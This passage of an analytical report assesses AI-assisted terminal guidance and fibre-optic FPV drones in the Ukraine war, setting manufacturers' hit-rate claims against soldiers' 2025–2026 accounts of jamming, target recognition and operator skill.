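In Ukrainska Pravda's *A weapon entirely immune to jamming* (2025), Oleksii Babenko, chief executive of the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy Drone, gave a similar explanation for the slow progress of guided drones. He said some companies had sent drones with weak guidance software to the front. He also said Russian jammers stood along the route rather than near the target, so operators risked losing a drone before they saw anything to lock on to.

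The Institute for the Study of War cites the same article without naming Babenko. It says jammers along the front line made it hard to stay in contact with drones "upon launch", whereas Ukrainska Pravda's wording implies only that the link could fail at some point before the target came into view. The institute also dates the remark to the summer of 2024, although the article appeared in January 2025. Both publications therefore report the same manufacturer's view, which may be about as old as Meier's.

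Meier and Babenko could both be right about different parts of the front. Both also had commercial reasons for their explanations, since Meier was selling terminal guidance and Babenko was explaining why it had developed more slowly than manufacturers expected.

The timing of jamming matters as well as its location. In C4ISRNET's *Of fiber optics and FPVs* (2025), an analyst with the call sign Alex, who helps train pilots in the Ukrainian National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, said jammers cannot run day and night because both armies are often short of power and people. Crews tend to switch them on after they notice a drone and work out who is flying it. A skilled pilot can therefore hit the target before the jamming starts, but if the first attempt fails, hitting it with the next drones is much harder.

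Terminal guidance may also make the first drone more likely to hit, which would reduce the crew's need to send a second one into active jamming. But if the Russians notice the first drone early and react quickly, they may cut its link before the operator can lock on.

According to Hambling's article, jamming brings down at least half of all FPV drones. Suppose a unit launches 100 manually flown drones and loses 50 to jamming. If 40 of those 50 fail in the last few hundred metres, where the operator could already have locked on, guidance could save up to 40 drones and, at a hit rate of 80% per lock, add up to 32 hits. If only ten of the 50 get that far, it would add up to eight. The software is equally resistant to jamming in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from where the drones lose contact. The sources consulted do not include a measured breakdown of these losses by distance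 from the target for any part of the front.

Radio quality therefore still matters in a drone with target lock. Alex said most of the Western FPV and small reconnaissance drones his unit had seen were poorly suited to current jamming. He recalled a European manufacturer of a larger strike drone telling him it had never tested the aircraft under similar conditions. He was more positive about two Western reconnaissance aircraft, the German Vector and the Polish FlyEye, whose makers have operations in Ukraine and respond quickly to feedback from units there.

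Alex did not mention Auterion. The company has staff in Kyiv and supplies its computers for Ukrainian airframes such as the Shrike, so it may have avoided some of the problems he described. The sources consulted do not give the share of Skynode drones that achieve target lock in heavily jammed areas, which would help to check this.

### Soldiers' and developers' experience in 2025

Euromaidan Press quotes the commander of the Typhoon unit, whom Hambling called Michael, as saying that his unit had tested AI targeting "a couple of times" and that the results were "quite inconclusive". He said the system could lock on only to targets that stood out clearly from their background. He added that finding targets was especially difficult in summer, presumably because leaves hide vehicles and soldiers.

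Michael saw some promising uses, such as attacks on cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads. The plain background of a road would help with the problem his unit had found. Hambling similarly reported that the software struggled to follow soldiers in woodland. It also could not choose the most vulnerable part of a tank, as a good pilot can.

Michael did not name the product, and a couple of tests are too few to estimate a hit rate. Hambling wrote that Ukrainian developers were saving money by using small computers that cost about $100, and that most FPV drones carried low-resolution cameras. If Michael's unit tested a system like that, an Auterion kit, which cost up to about $1,500 under the Pentagon contract, may not have some of the same problems, but a more powerful computer would not make a camouflaged vehicle easy to see.

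Developers claimed that their guided drones hit 80% of the time, but Michael said that a skilled pilot with well-prepared equipment could do as well. Later in 2025, Alex estimated success rates of 70 to 80% for the best FPV pilots, 40 to 50% for those of middling skill and as little as 20% for beginners. Michael and Alex belong to the same specialist unit, which has its own engineers, and their estimates for the best pilots are well above the 30 to 50% that front-line operators gave CSIS for highly skilled pilots.

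Even if Michael is right, guidance could still be useful because skilled pilots are scarce. Alex said that Ukraine was short of them and that it took at least three months to train someone with no experience to beginner level. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in as little as 30 minutes to a day. If guidance raised a beginner's success rate from 20% to 60%, for example, the beginner would hit three times as many targets, though they would still do worse than Typhoon's best pilots.

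The short training time is somewhat misleading for a kit like Auterion's. Guidance removes the need to steer accurately in the last few seconds, which is difficult, but operators still need most of their other skills. Tapping on a target may take minutes to learn, but the operator still has to fly most of the way by hand, and Alex said FPV pilots also need to understand radios and repair their own drones.

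In May 2025, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer who had been testing guided drones for almost two years called the technology "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War. The manufacturer said that it worked normally on fixed-wing aircraft that fly longer distances, but only moderately well on the small drones that soldiers use along the front line. Crews had trouble getting quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, close enough to a target to use the guidance, which is consistent with Babenko's complaint. The software also had difficulty following moving targets, and the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target from 500 metres.

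The last point conflicts with Auterion's claim of a one-kilometre tracking range, unless the company's camera is much better or its figure applies to a large vehicle in good light. A range of less than 500 metres would leave no more than 200 to 300 metres between the lock and the edge of a typical local jamming zone. The manufacturer did not say which system produced these results, so they do not disprove Auterion's figure, but it had worked on the technology for a long time and had little to gain from calling it immature.

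The institute concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI-guided drones at scale in early June 2025. Most of Auterion's deliveries came after the Pentagon's order that July, so these complaints predate them.

### Fibre-optic drones

While guidance software was still unreliable, both armies turned to fibre-optic drones as a simpler answer to jamming. These drones unwind a thin cable as they fly, which carries the pilot's commands and the video. The Kyiv Independent compared them to the wire-guided anti-tank missiles of the Cold War. As long as the cable is intact, the pilot has a clear picture all the way to the target, and neither jammers nor hills can block the signal. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian forces began to cause Ukraine serious difficulties with these drones in mid-2024. The institute also cites a Ukrainian company commander who said Ukrainian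 forces were concentrating on fibre-optic drones too.

For a unit that keeps losing drones on the way to the target, the cable has a clear advantage over terminal guidance because it works from take-off. It also lets the pilot correct the approach until the last moment, abort the attack and see whether the drone struck, none of which is possible with a terminal-guidance drone that has lost its link. But a cable does not help a pilot who cannot steer accurately.

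Artillery fire, wind, power lines and other Ukrainian drones can damage a fibre-optic drone's cable, and pilots have to plan their routes around obstacles. Alex told C4ISRNET that units could expect a success rate of about 40 to 50% at best with fibre-optic drones. He estimated 70 to 80% for the best pilots with ordinary radio-controlled drones, but did not say whether they were flying in equally heavy jamming.

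Fibre-optic drones are a useful comparison for Meier's claim because a weapon can be impossible to jam and still have a moderate hit rate. Unlike Skynode, they are immune to jamming for the whole flight, but Alex estimates that they fail at least half the time. Many of those failures come from the cable, so the figure can't be applied to a drone without one.

Ukraine has continued to work on several solutions at once. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes a January 2026 visit to a Ukrainian strike unit's workshop, where engineers were constantly improving both fibre-optic and radio control. Mykhailo Fedorov, who became defence minister, called fibre-optic drones a "game changer" but expected autonomous drones to be the next stage of the war, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Fields Jam-Resistant 50km Fiber-Optic Drones*.

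### Target lock in 2026

By the summer of 2026, Ukrainian soldiers could choose from 46 AI products for drones on the state's online marketplace for military equipment, including modules for automatic terminal guidance. ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* reported this from a defence ministry announcement. Some of the systems keep a drone moving towards its target after it loses contact with the operator. The ministry aims to equip every drone at the front with computer vision and AI, and Ukrainian forces were already using more than 70 such systems, according to Дзеркало тижня's *Понад 70 систем із ШІ*.

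Ukraine has also said that strikes using AI rose tenfold in 2026, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The summary does not give the starting number or the share of attacks that succeeded, and "using AI" may cover much more than target lock. Even so, such rapid growth would be surprising if most units still found the technology as disappointing as Michael had.

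Operators now use AI to find targets as well as to follow them. A speaker in Мартищенко's *Знайшов* ("Found It"), an October 2026 report by Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, praises software that picks out a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a square, even when a person might not see it. That is at least twice the distance at which the manufacturer said in 2025 that FPV cameras failed. The New York Times' *Enter the killer robots* reported in May 2026 that AI was most helpful in recognising targets, such as a camouflaged tank in a forest.

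These accounts suggest that one complaint from 2025, that targets had to stand out from their background, no longer applies to every system. They don't show whether it still applies to terminal guidance, because software that can briefly spot a tank among trees may still lose it as the drone descends and branches pass in front of the camera. In the remark Radio Svoboda quoted, the speaker did not name a product, and The New York Times was describing the technology in general.

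The defence ministry says that a person still makes the final decision about what its systems strike, although the Radio Svoboda headline says that drones now find and hit targets "without an operator". In September 2026, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* also reported that AI could help a drone navigate, recognise targets and correct its course under jamming but could not yet fully replace the operator, a description that fits Auterion's kit.

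*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026), an October report for the American broadcaster NPR, shows an operator with the call sign Professor flying a Lupynis-10-TFL-1. The drone comes from Azhnyuk's company, The Fourth Law, not from Auterion. Professor was flying it at a test site in central Ukraine, away from the jammers on the front line.

The 2026 accounts contain less about the other two complaints, that small drones often lose contact before they can lock on and that the software struggles with moving targets. Longer recognition ranges should help with the first, because a drone that can lock on from a kilometre away needs its radio link for less of the flight. They would not help a drone that loses its link five kilometres from the target. Auterion promised in July 2026 that the guided Shrike would hit moving targets precisely, but the sources consulted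 include no account from a Ukrainian crew that has used it against one.
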